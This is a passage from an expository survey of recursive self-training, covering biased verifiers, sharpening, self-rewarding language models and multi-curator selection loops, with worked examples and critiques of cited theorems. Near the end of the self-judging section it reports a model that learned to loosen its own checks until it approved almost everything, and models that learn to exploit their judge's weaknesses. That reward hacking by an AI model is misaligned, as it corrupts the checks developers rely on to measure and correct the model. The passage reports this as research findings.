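The first term shrinks at a constant rate. The second goes to zero if the number of accepted samples $n$ grows without limit, and the model then converges to $\theta_c$. With constant $n$, the model keeps fluctuating around $\theta_c$, and for $\rho = 0.8$ the second term stays below $2.2\,p\sigma^2/n$.

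In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied how fast the number of samples should grow on a fixed training budget. In their Gaussian example, the best plan multiplies the number of accepted samples by $1/\rho$ each round, which is 25 per cent growth for $\rho = 0.8$. Later rounds shrink the sampling errors of earlier ones, so precision matters most near the end. But they measure success by the verifier's reward, so their plan gets the model to the verifier's optimum more efficiently whether or not that optimum is correct.

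The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges to the verifier's centre but not where it converges, so loosening a biased verifier only delays the effect of the bias. If the verifier accepts values within one standard deviation of its centre, each round reduces the distance to the centre to at most 29 per cent of what it was. The figure is 77 per cent for two standard deviations and 97.3 per cent for three. Reducing the distance to a tenth therefore takes at most 2, 9 and 86 rounds respectively. (The printed formula for $\rho$ contains the interval's midpoint where it needs half the interval's width.)

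A verifier that limits values on only one side has no centre. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects values that are too high but never those that are too low, the estimate drifts down without bound, though more slowly as fewer values fail the test.

### An error that falls and then rises

The estimate's path is easy to calculate in Yang and colleagues' example, where the verifier has a gradual cut-off and accepts a value at distance $d$ from its centre with probability $e^{-d^2/2\kappa^2}$. Filtering then multiplies one bell curve by another, so each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the verifier's centre by $\kappa^2/(\kappa^2+\sigma^2)$. For $\kappa = 2\sigma$, this factor is 0.8. If the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.5 and the first estimate is $-2$, with $\sigma = 1$ and no sampling noise, the estimate after $t$ rounds is $0.5 - 2.5 \times 0.8^t$.

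| Round | Estimate | Error | Share of outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 48% |
| 3 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 76% |
| 5 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 84% |
| 7 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 89% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 89% |

The estimate comes very close to the truth in round 7, but it then continues towards the verifier's centre and the error rises back towards 0.5.

This path depends on where the loop starts. From $+3$, the error would fall steadily to 0.5 and never rise. From 0.3, every round would make it worse. A developer doesn't know which case applies, so the average over possible starting samples is more informative. If the first estimate has variance $v$ around the truth and the verifier's centre is off by $b$, the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is

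$$b^2(1-0.8^t)^2 + v\cdot 0.8^{2t}$$

The first term is the bias that the model has absorbed so far, and the second is what remains of its original variance.

| Verifier's bias, in standard errors of the first estimate | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 7 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 2.54 | 4 |
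| 4 | 1.28 | 4.07 | 10.0 | 16 |

*(Expected squared error as a multiple of its starting value.)*

These rows cover the three kinds of long-run behaviour that Yi and colleagues describe. An unbiased verifier keeps improving the model, a mildly biased one improves it for a while, and a strongly biased one makes it worse. For this verifier, the first round helps on average if the bias is below three standard errors, but the model ends up better than it started only if the bias is below one. Between those thresholds, a developer would see an average improvement after one round but would end up with a worse model than the original if the loop kept running.

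The table gives the verifier's bias in standard errors of the model's first estimate, so the values depend on the model as well as the verifier. With 100 times as much real data, the standard error is one tenth as large, and a bias of half a standard error becomes a bias of five standard errors. A verifier that improves a weak model can therefore make a good one worse.

### Knowing when to stop

The verifier's judgements can't show which round is best. In the example, the acceptance rate rises from 48 to 87 per cent while the model improves, then keeps rising while the model gets worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) gives the general reason. The training signal depends only on the verifier's decisions, so the loop removes errors that the verifier can detect and keeps those that it can't.

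A developer therefore needs a large enough set of test data chosen without the verifier. In the example, the estimate moves by only 0.1 between rounds 7 and 8. The average of 100 fresh measurements is uncertain by about that much, so a developer could use it to tell that round 20 was too late but could hardly distinguish round 7 from round 8.

Even a clear reversal on good test data doesn't prove that the verifier is biased. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, found the same U-shaped error in a regression loop with no verifier. Their model has more weights than data points, and each refit loses part of the previous estimate. In a case with a strong signal and twice as many weights as data points, each round halves the error from noise in the original labels and keeps 96 per cent of the signal. Early rounds therefore mostly remove noise, while later ones remove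 signal until the estimate reaches zero. They also give a way to choose the stopping round from the data and prove it accurate for their loop, but the proof doesn't cover loops with a verifier.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first checked the theory on simulated regressions with eight weights. The gains and losses after one round closely matched its predictions across a range of biases and radii. In a 60-round run with a bias of 1 and a sample size that grew from 100 to 5,500, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre, and it converged sooner with a stricter verifier. Random inputs and differently shaped verifier regions produced the same behaviour.

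The next test used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Yi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 real images, then for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The verifier was a separate network that estimated how likely each image was to be real. They kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of images of each digit, because the digits easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set. The best run reached an FID of 21.17 (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of the same kind of model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images degraded severely.

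The strong verifier in this experiment had trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or made the generator worse. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, the strong verifier prevented collapse but didn't improve the FID. So the loop transferred knowledge from the verifier to the generator. This is useful when the verifier is a person or a stronger model whose training data the developer can't get, but a developer who had the 60,000 images would do better to train the generator on them directly.

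Yi and colleagues also found the reversal in the negative ELBO, which estimates how poorly a model predicts unseen real images. In separate runs of 50 rounds, it improved until about round 10 to 15 and then got worse, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round changed how quickly the negative ELBO moved but hardly affected its final value, as the theory predicts. The FID kept improving, so a developer who watched only the FID would have kept training after the negative ELBO began to worsen.

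These results fit the theory less closely than they appear to, because the theoretical verifier applies a fixed standard, whereas a rule that keeps the top 10 per cent of images gets stricter as the images improve.

In the last experiment, Yi and colleagues first fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles and then trained on the best eighth of its own summaries. Its Rouge-1 score on new articles rose over the first rounds and then levelled off, while the score of an unfiltered loop fluctuated around its starting value. The gain was small, at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

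Like Feng and colleagues' oracle, this verifier ranked the summaries by their Rouge-1 overlap with human reference summaries. The final test also used Rouge-1, so the verifier had almost no bias relative to the test, and the experiment was very unlikely to show a reversal. The experiment is evidence that gains can last for several rounds when the curator has reference summaries, which make judging much easier.

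### Random inputs and adjustable noise

Sheen and Zhou analysed a more general regression loop in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026). They draw the synthetic inputs at random instead of along fixed directions, and they let the developer set the noise $\tilde\sigma$ with which the model generates its answers, much as one sets the temperature of a language model. The verifier accepts an answer if it is within $\delta$ of the true regression value, so it is centred on the truth and has no bias.

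The first model estimates $d$ weights from $n$ real data points, with a typical prediction error of $\epsilon = \sqrt{d/n}$. It then generates $m$ answers, and the accepted ones determine all the weights of the next model. The squared error after one round has two parts, up to constant factors.

| Threshold and noise | Inherited from the first model | New sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier, or $\delta$ above both $\tilde\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ | $d/n$ | $d\tilde\sigma^2/m$ |
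| $\delta$ below $\tilde\sigma$, and $\tilde\sigma$ above $\epsilon$ | $(d/n)(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$ | $d\,\delta\,\tilde\sigma/m$ |
| $\delta$ below $\tilde\sigma$, and $\tilde\sigma$ below $\epsilon$ | $(d/n)(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$ | $(d\,\delta\,\epsilon/m)\,(1+1/(n\tilde\sigma^2))$ |
| $\tilde\sigma$ below $\delta$, and $\delta$ below $\epsilon$ | $d/n$ | $(d\,\tilde\sigma^2\epsilon/(m\delta))\,(1+1/(n\delta^2))$ |

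When the interval is much narrower than the noise, the accepted values spread almost evenly across it and have variance $\delta^2/3$. The slope of $T$ in Yi and colleagues' contraction is then $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^2/3$, so each round multiplies the squared error by $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4/9$. Sheen and Zhou prove a bound with the same fourth power for repeated rounds with random inputs. Each round multiplies the inherited error by at most $2(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4/9$, provided that the threshold is strict enough, enough samples pass and the first error is no larger than the noise. With a constant number of samples per round, a sampling error of order at most $d\,\delta\,\tilde\sigma/m$ remains. They also prove that with a loose verifier, cutting the error by a fixed proportion takes at least on the order of $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^2$ rounds.

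The last row of the table shows a case that can't arise with fixed inputs. If the model generates answers with almost no noise, its error on a given question is about the same every time. The verifier then accepts only the questions that the model already answers well, so the next model learns nothing about the mistakes on the others. With more noise, some answers to hard questions land near the truth by luck, and the verifier can select them. Too much noise increases the sampling error, so an intermediate level works best.

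Stricter filtering can also make the model worse, particularly if the developer retrains only some of the weights, as in many parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. The frozen weights keep their errors, which disturb the fit of the other weights, and a strict filter leaves fewer samples to average out the disturbance. When the generation noise is large, the sampling error is lowest at a threshold near $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of frozen weights.

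Sheen and Zhou tested this on human ratings of how similar two sentences are, using 762 features from a fixed sentence encoder. They trained the first model on 2,048 ratings, and the verifier accepted a generated rating if it was close enough to the human one. Intermediate thresholds and intermediate noise gave the lowest error, whether they retrained all the weights or only half of them. For full retraining, this differs from the theory with large noise, which predicts that stricter filtering is better. Sheen and Zhou suggest that inconsistencies in the human ratings may have affected the result.

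These results assume an unbiased verifier, so they do not directly test Yi and colleagues' main warning, but the repeated-rounds theorem extends that warning to random inputs. The loop depends on the truth only through the acceptance rule. If a biased verifier's centre replaces the truth in that rule, the same proof shows that the model approaches the biased centre at the same rate.

### What a linear model leaves out

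Both analyses fix the noise from the start and retrain only the weights, so they cannot show the loss of variety that could occur in a real loop. Values that pass a cut-off at two standard deviations have 77 per cent of the original variance, so a model that also learned its spread from them would generate a narrower range in the next round.

Convergence to the verifier's centre also depends on this fixed noise. With a sharp cut-off, a perfect learner would copy the accepted values exactly. All its outputs would then pass, and the loop would stop changing, usually before it reached the centre. The linear model adds fresh noise in every round, so the verifier keeps rejecting some outputs. With the gradual verifier from the worked example, a perfect learner would keep moving towards the centre, but more slowly than the linear model. After seven rounds, it would still be at 36 per cent of its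 original distance from the centre, compared with 21 per cent for the linear model, and it would have lost 64 per cent of its variance. Other learners can therefore also show an early gain followed by a loss, as can happen with graded rewards, but the linear model's timing doesn't carry over to them.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has a more basic limit. It measures quality as the distance to one true set of weights, but natural language may not have a single true model. Many summaries of an article can be equally good, and a verifier that accepts all of them has no single best guess for the model to converge to.

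## When the model judges its own output

Most of the curators so far had information the model lacked, often an answer key or more real data. Developers often have no such curator, so they use the model to grade its own answers. Only the prompts then come from outside the loop, and it isn't obvious how the model could improve.

### Rewarding the most probable answer

The simplest way for a model to judge an output is by the probability it assigns to that output. Let the reward be $\gamma \log p_t(x)$, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the curator prefers probable outputs. With a very large pool, one round is an exponential tilt by $e^r = p_t(x)^\gamma$, so

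$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These sum to 0.38, so the new probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After $t$ rounds, the loop has raised the original distribution to the power $(1+\gamma)^t$ and rescaled it.

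A developer could also keep the starting model as the judge throughout. The reward is then always $\gamma \log p_0(x)$, and the exponent after $t$ rounds is only $1 + \gamma t$.

| Round | Current model judges | Starting model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 |
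| 5 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.00 |

*(With $\gamma = 1$ and a very large pool; rounded.)*

Both loops end up producing the answer the starting model was most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. If the correct answer is the one that starts at 30 per cent, the self-judging loop has almost eliminated it by round 3.

Accuracy over many questions can still rise. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with probability $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. If every question has three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a randomly drawn answer is right $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38$ per cent of the time. The loop ends with the model always giving its most probable answer, which is right 50 per cent of the time. A calibrated model cannot lose accuracy this way, because its highest probability is at least as large as the sum of the squared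 probabilities.

The developer could have reached the same 50 per cent accuracy without any further training, by taking the original model's most probable answer to each question. The loop also destroys calibration, since the final model gives every answer with near certainty but is wrong half the time.

### Sharpening

For long answers, finding a model's favourite answer is hard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, built a theory of self-improvement on this difficulty. They start from the objection that self-training cannot create information the model doesn't already contain, which follows from the data-processing inequality. They reply that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to reach by ordinary sampling, so self-training can help by reducing the computation needed to reach it.

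A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut for finding a probable response, takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable response overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and that A has three equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a response of probability 0.2, although the response that starts with B has probability 0.4. Finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known, but computing the probability of a response that is already written is easy.

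Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses that it scores highly itself. In the case they analyse, the score is the starting model's log-probability, as in the right-hand column of the table. A model is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives the starting model's most probable response a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Once that probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding always finds the response.

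One of Huang and colleagues' two algorithms samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on it. The other uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty $\beta$, whose ideal result is the starting distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. Sampling can find the model's most probable response only if that response is among those drawn, so the number of samples needed depends on the coverage coefficient $C$, the average over prompts of one divided by that response's probability. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples any such method needs grows, in the worst case, roughly in proportion to $C$, and that the first algorithm comes close to this limit.

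If the favourite has probability 1 per cent, about 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. Accepting a response that is nearly as probable as the favourite greatly weakens the requirement. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can also avoid the dependence on $C$ for some kinds of model.

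None of these theorems involves correctness, so whether probable responses tend to be good ones is an empirical question. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven general-purpose models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They sampled up to 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable. For every model and task, this did better than a single random response, and on each task it also beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 responses.

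The method failed when the model was too weak for its probabilities to carry much information. It also failed for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so the most probable responses were short and left out the working the model needed to reach the right answer.

Huang and colleagues then trained two of the models to reproduce these gains. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose over greedy decoding by a relative 19 per cent on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, 12 per cent on a logic task and 2 per cent on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained about 9 per cent on MATH, though results varied widely between runs. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run and from pairs of models and tasks that had already looked promising. They also cover only one round.

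### What "prevents collapse" guarantees

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse many rounds of training. They prove that without enough real data, errors grow exponentially, much faster than in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression loop, where they grow steadily. They then add a filter that uses the model's internal confidence and no outside check, derive error bounds for finite samples, and conclude that self-verification alone can prevent collapse even when all the training data is synthetic.

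Here "prevents collapse" means training stays stable and performance doesn't degrade. A model that starts at 40 per cent accuracy and stays there would meet that standard, so the result doesn't imply improvement. The filter uses the fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each prompt, so the reward behind the curation is also fixed. A perfect learner would end up producing only the outputs the base model scores highest.

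A later theorem by the same group is more explicit about what such loops achieve. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, let the current model judge, with its own log-probability as the reward. Let $n$ be the number of training examples per round and $C_0$ the coverage coefficient of the first model. The theorem limits how often, after $T$ rounds, the model gives its own favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

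$$\frac{1}{\Delta\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{C_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop assigns to its most likely output on any prompt, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely output and the second most likely. The theorem assumes that both are above zero in every round and that the learner can represent the best solution to its training objective.

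Fu and colleagues emphasise that the second term in the brackets, which contains the influence of the first model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and they use this to explain why self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But the definition of $c$ includes the first model, so $C_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the second term is never larger than the first term, which doesn't shrink. If $c$ is 0.01, the sum in the brackets is at most 20 after one round and never falls below 10. The bound therefore improves by at most a factor of two, however many rounds the loop runs.

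The theorem also concerns only the model's agreement with itself. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". A model that gives the same answer to a prompt every time satisfies the guarantee perfectly, even if all its answers are wrong. This consistency is useful for an arithmetic problem with one correct answer, but if the prompt asks for a short story, it means the model writes the same story every time.

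Other researchers blame collapse on the confidence that this filter selects for. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes the opposite remedy of training less on tokens that the model already predicts confidently.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tried both remedies on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. The paper measured overconfidence on 600 separate multiple-choice questions as average confidence minus accuracy, after calibrating the starting model.

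| Training data or method | Accuracy after five rounds | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 56.7% | +4.9 |
| Random half | 56.4% | −0.3 |
| More confident half | 56.2% | +4.6 |
| All answers, ignoring confident tokens | 56.8% | −1.9 |

*(The starting accuracy was 57.3 per cent. The "more confident half" figures come from a single run and the others from three.)*

Compared with keeping a random half, filtering by confidence made the model more overconfident and left its accuracy about the same. This is weak evidence against the 2025 theorem because the loop generated only one answer per question. The filter could therefore select questions on which the model was confident, but it could not choose the best of several answers to the same question.

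Sumit and colleagues also explain why the unfiltered loop became overconfident. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average training signal is zero, so the model should not drift systematically. Their standard loop broke this condition by training on each answer twice and by cutting off improbable tokens during sampling. When they removed both practices, the variety of the model's answers, measured by entropy, stayed level for five rounds in a single run. Selecting answers by confidence is a deliberate departure from exact sampling.

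### The gap between checking and generating

A model can judge in other ways than by probability. A developer can show it a finished answer and ask whether the answer is correct, and this may be an easier task than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much easier. Let $J(f)$ be the average true value of a generator $f$'s outputs, and let $f_g$ be the distribution of those outputs after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

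$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Measuring the gap before retraining separates what the model can recognise from the effects of training, such as learning to put answers in the required format.

On a question that the model answers correctly with probability $a$, suppose the verifier keeps correct answers with probability $\varphi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. The gap is then

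$$\frac{a(1-a)(\varphi-\psi)}{a\varphi+(1-a)\psi}$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.7$, a question that the model gets right half the time has a gap of 6.3 percentage points. At 95 per cent accuracy, the gap is only 1.1 points, because few mistakes are left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by the largest gap still possible.

They measured these gaps for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 responses to each question. The gap varied with the task and the model. With some ways of asking for a judgement, the relative gap on mathematics rose steadily with the computation used to pretrain the model. Very small models mostly had no gap, even though they solved some of the problems.

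Filtering barely improved accuracy on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 41 per cent of the time, and filtering its answers added at most 0.3 points. Asking a model to check its answer doesn't give it a fact it hasn't learned, such as who won an election.

Sudoku should be ideal for self-filtering, since checking a finished grid takes far less work than solving one. On 4 × 4 puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering its own answers raised this to 25.8 per cent. The smaller models gained nothing, so even when checking is easy in theory, self-filtering helps only if the model can do the checking.

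Different kinds of checks also catch different mistakes. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed several checks by the same Qwen-2 model, the gap was usually larger than with any single check. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 5.3 to 7.7 points.

### What happens over several rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the loop repeatedly on school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate regardless of model size. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's accuracy gain came from following the required answer format, not from better mathematics.

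The formula for the gap shows one way this can happen even if the verifier stays equally good. As the loop continues, the model comes to answer each question either almost always correctly or almost always wrongly, so $a(1-a)$ goes to zero. Suppose a model gets one question right 70 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time, and the loop makes it always right on the first and always wrong on the second. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 45 to 50 per cent. With 16 attempts at each, it would originally have solved both almost every time, but now it solves only the first. Song and colleagues also found that, over the rounds, the success rate rose when the model had a few attempts and fell when it had many.

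The best-known experiment of this kind is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model writes several answers to each instruction and is then prompted to judge and score them. It trains on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Over three rounds, the model improved at following instructions and at judging. The paper describes this as a virtuous circle, though one in which the improvement is likely to level off in realistic settings.

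*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) shows how early that can happen. It ran a self-judging loop for three rounds on two models that had already been through one round of DPO. A separate judge compared their answers with those of a reference model. The win rate, corrected for length, rose from 20.3 to 21.8 per cent and then fell to 16.9 per cent for the model based on Llama-3-8B. For Zephyr-7B it fell from 15.4 to 14.1 to 14.0 per cent. The paper's own method, which takes the reward from the model's probabilities instead of a written judgement, also got worse in the third round. Every round used the same prompts, and the paper suggests that new ones might have reduced the drop.

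The levelling off may occur because the judge stops improving. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such a judge gives less useful feedback, and the model learns to exploit its weaknesses. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model grade its own judgements and trains it on those grades. Because the model is still assessing itself, a mistake it makes both when judging and when grading its judgements would go uncorrected.

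A model's judging can also get worse during training. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model writes responses and checks them against a list of requirements. An update can increase the reward by improving the responses or by making the checks more lenient, and training rewards both equally. Without safeguards, the model came to approve almost everything. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped by about 19 points over 400 training steps and ended well below where it had started.

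### When self-judging helps without new information

The data-processing inequality does limit what the model can know, but it doesn't limit how well the model uses what it knows. The Sudoku result needed no outside facts, because the rules and the finished grid are enough to check an answer. Self-judging also helps when correct answers agree with each other and mistakes are scattered. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, choosing the most common answer among a model's responses generally gave larger gains than choosing the single most probable response. A model can reach the right number by several routes, even if none of them is very probable alone.

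A vote of this kind may also slow the loss of variety. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured repetition in a mathematics training loop by Self-BLEU, a score that rises as a model's outputs become more alike. Without any filter, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64. It reached only about 0.40 when either majority voting or an answer key selected the outputs. But when most of the responses share a mistake, a vote keeps those responses and removes any correct ones.

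Many loops described as self-improvement also receive some outside information. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model trains on selected examples of good step-by-step judging before it begins to judge its own output. Song and colleagues used correct answers to find the best cut-offs for their filters. Even a developer who uses a labelled test set only to decide which round to keep adds outside information.

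## Several curators with different preferences

Training data often passes through more than one curator. Curators may select in sequence, as when a company filters a dataset before training on it and users then choose which of the new model's outputs to post online. Or a labelling firm may send each pool of candidates to a rater picked at random from many with different tastes. When pools are large, sequential selection narrows the output, while random assignment can preserve variety.

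### Multiplying weights or averaging them

Suppose two curators have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. With a very large pool, the first curator's selection multiplies each probability by $e^{r_1}$ and rescales. If the second curator then selects from the result, each probability is multiplied again, by $e^{r_2}$. A round that includes both selections gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r_1(x)+r_2(x)}$$

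This is the same as having one curator whose reward is the sum of the two curators' rewards. The results for a single fixed reward therefore apply, and only the outputs with the highest sum remain in the end.

Now suppose that the first curator makes each selection with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. The training data is a mixture of their choices, so the curation weights are averaged:

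$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = \frac{q}{Z_1}\,e^{r_1(x)} + \frac{1-q}{Z_2}\,e^{r_2(x)}$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the current averages of $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$ over the model's outputs. If the model seldom produces outputs that the first curator likes, $Z_1$ is small and those outputs get a large boost, which protects them while they are rare. The same is true of $Z_2$ and the second curator.

In an example with three outputs, A, B and C, the first curator gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 0, the second does the reverse, and both give C a reward of 2. The model starts by producing all three equally often, and $q = 0.5$.

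| Round | One after the other: A, B, C | Drawn at random: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 21%, 21%, 58% | 37%, 37%, 26% |
| 3 | 5%, 5%, 91% | 43%, 43%, 15% |
| 5 | 1%, 1%, 99% | 46%, 46%, 8% |
| 10 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 49%, 49%, 1% |

*(Very large pools; rounded.)*

The sequential loop ends with the compromise C, which has the highest total reward, while the random loop ends with equal shares of A and B. If A fell to 1 per cent and B made up the rest, one round of random selection would raise A to 8.5 per cent. The sequential loop would leave both shares unchanged, because A and B have the same total reward.

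This protection depends on one curator judging the whole pool. If each candidate gets its own random noise, as in Zhao and colleagues' model of noisy choosers, each output still has a single averaged weight, and the loop lacks this protection.

### An owner and a public

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study curators who select in sequence. A model's owner filters a public dataset using a reward $r_O$ and trains the model on the filtered data. The public then selects from the model's outputs using its own reward $r_P$, and the selected outputs are added to the dataset for the next round. Both select by the Bradley-Terry rule, and over time curated synthetic data dominates the dataset.

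Let $A_O$ be the set of outputs that the owner ranks highest and $A_P$ the set that the public ranks highest. The paper describes three regimes.

- If the two sets are the same, the loop converges to the initial distribution restricted to that set. Agreement does not protect variety, and if there is only one best output, the model ends up producing nothing else.
- If the sets overlap, only the outputs in both remain. An output that the owner ranks highest but the public doesn't will disappear, as will one that only the public ranks highest.
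- If the sets have nothing in common, the owner decides which outputs remain, and the public can only choose among them. The loop ends with the members of $A_O$ that the public likes best.

The first two results agree with the tilt formula. When some outputs give both curators their highest reward, those outputs must also have the highest sum of the two rewards. The third result does not agree with the formula.

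### Does the owner win by going first?

Suppose there are only two outputs, A and B, and the owner prefers A by 1 while the public prefers B by 3. According to the third result, only A remains. But in a large-pool loop, the owner's selection multiplies the odds of A over B by $e$, and the public's multiplies them by $e^{-3}$. Each full round therefore divides the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If A and B start out equally likely, A's share falls to 0.25 per cent after three rounds.

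The order of selection makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. Keeping old data slows the change but doesn't alter the end point, which is the maximum of $r_O + r_P$. That maximum lies in $A_O$ only if no other output raises the public's reward by more than it lowers the owner's.

When pools are small, the order in which the curators select has a slight effect. An endless alternation that begins with the public is the same as one that begins with the owner, except for one extra selection at the start. With pools of two and equally strong opposed preferences of 2, A wins if its initial share is above 41 per cent when the owner goes first, or above 59 per cent when the public does. The order therefore matters in this case only if the initial share is between those figures. In the example where the public's preference is 3 and the owner's is 1, B wins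 from any initial share, even with pools of two.

Falahati and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a first-mover advantage. They say that outputs outside $A_O$ vanish first and the public's choices then refine what remains. This would happen if the owner's selection ran to completion before the public's began, or if the owner rejected everything outside $A_O$ outright. Both assumptions are much stronger than the owner going first. A Bradley-Terry owner sometimes keeps its second choice, which the public can then make more common. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026) repeats the claim that the order of curators is critical, but the owner-first result doesn't hold for the alternating loop without one of these assumptions.

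The paper's simulation doesn't settle the matter. Each curator favoured a circle of radius 1 in the plane, with a constant reward inside it and a penalty outside that grew with distance. In the test with disjoint optima, the circles' centres were 3 apart. The sum of the rewards is then highest at two points, where each circle comes closest to the other, so the tilt formula predicts a tie between them.

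Falahati and colleagues report that the loop settled in the owner's circle, on the side nearest the public's. But the model trains immediately after the owner's selection. At the noise level they used, one selection by the owner from a large pool multiplies the odds of its own edge point over the public's by about 400. The model generated only 200 new points per round, so the public may have had no points from its own circle to choose. An owner can gain an advantage this way, but it comes from small samples, not from the Bradley-Terry rule.

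They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, with curators who preferred different sentence lengths. In the disjoint test, the public wanted sentences of 5 or 6 words, and the output settled at around 4. The paper gives the owner's range as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another. The result fits the owner-first theorem if the range is 3 to 4, because 4 is then the longest length the owner accepts, but if the range is 1 to 3, the result is a compromise outside both the owner's and the public's ranges.

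In the large-pool loop, a curator can gain by exaggerating its preferences, although another theorem in the paper states that neither curator can gain by misreporting them. The owner who prefers A by 1 could select as though it preferred A by 4, and A would then win against the public's preference of 3. When curators select in turn, their influence depends on how strongly they select, and a curator who cares more about the outcome can't be told apart from one who exaggerates.

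### Three properties that conflict

The best-known result of *The Alignment Game* is an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different sets of best outputs, the theorem says that a loop can't have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage:** the outputs that only the owner ranks highest keep some minimum share of the probability in the long run, and so do those that only the public ranks highest.
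- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two rewards leaves the end point unchanged.
- **Independence from the start:** all initial models that can produce every output lead to the same end point.

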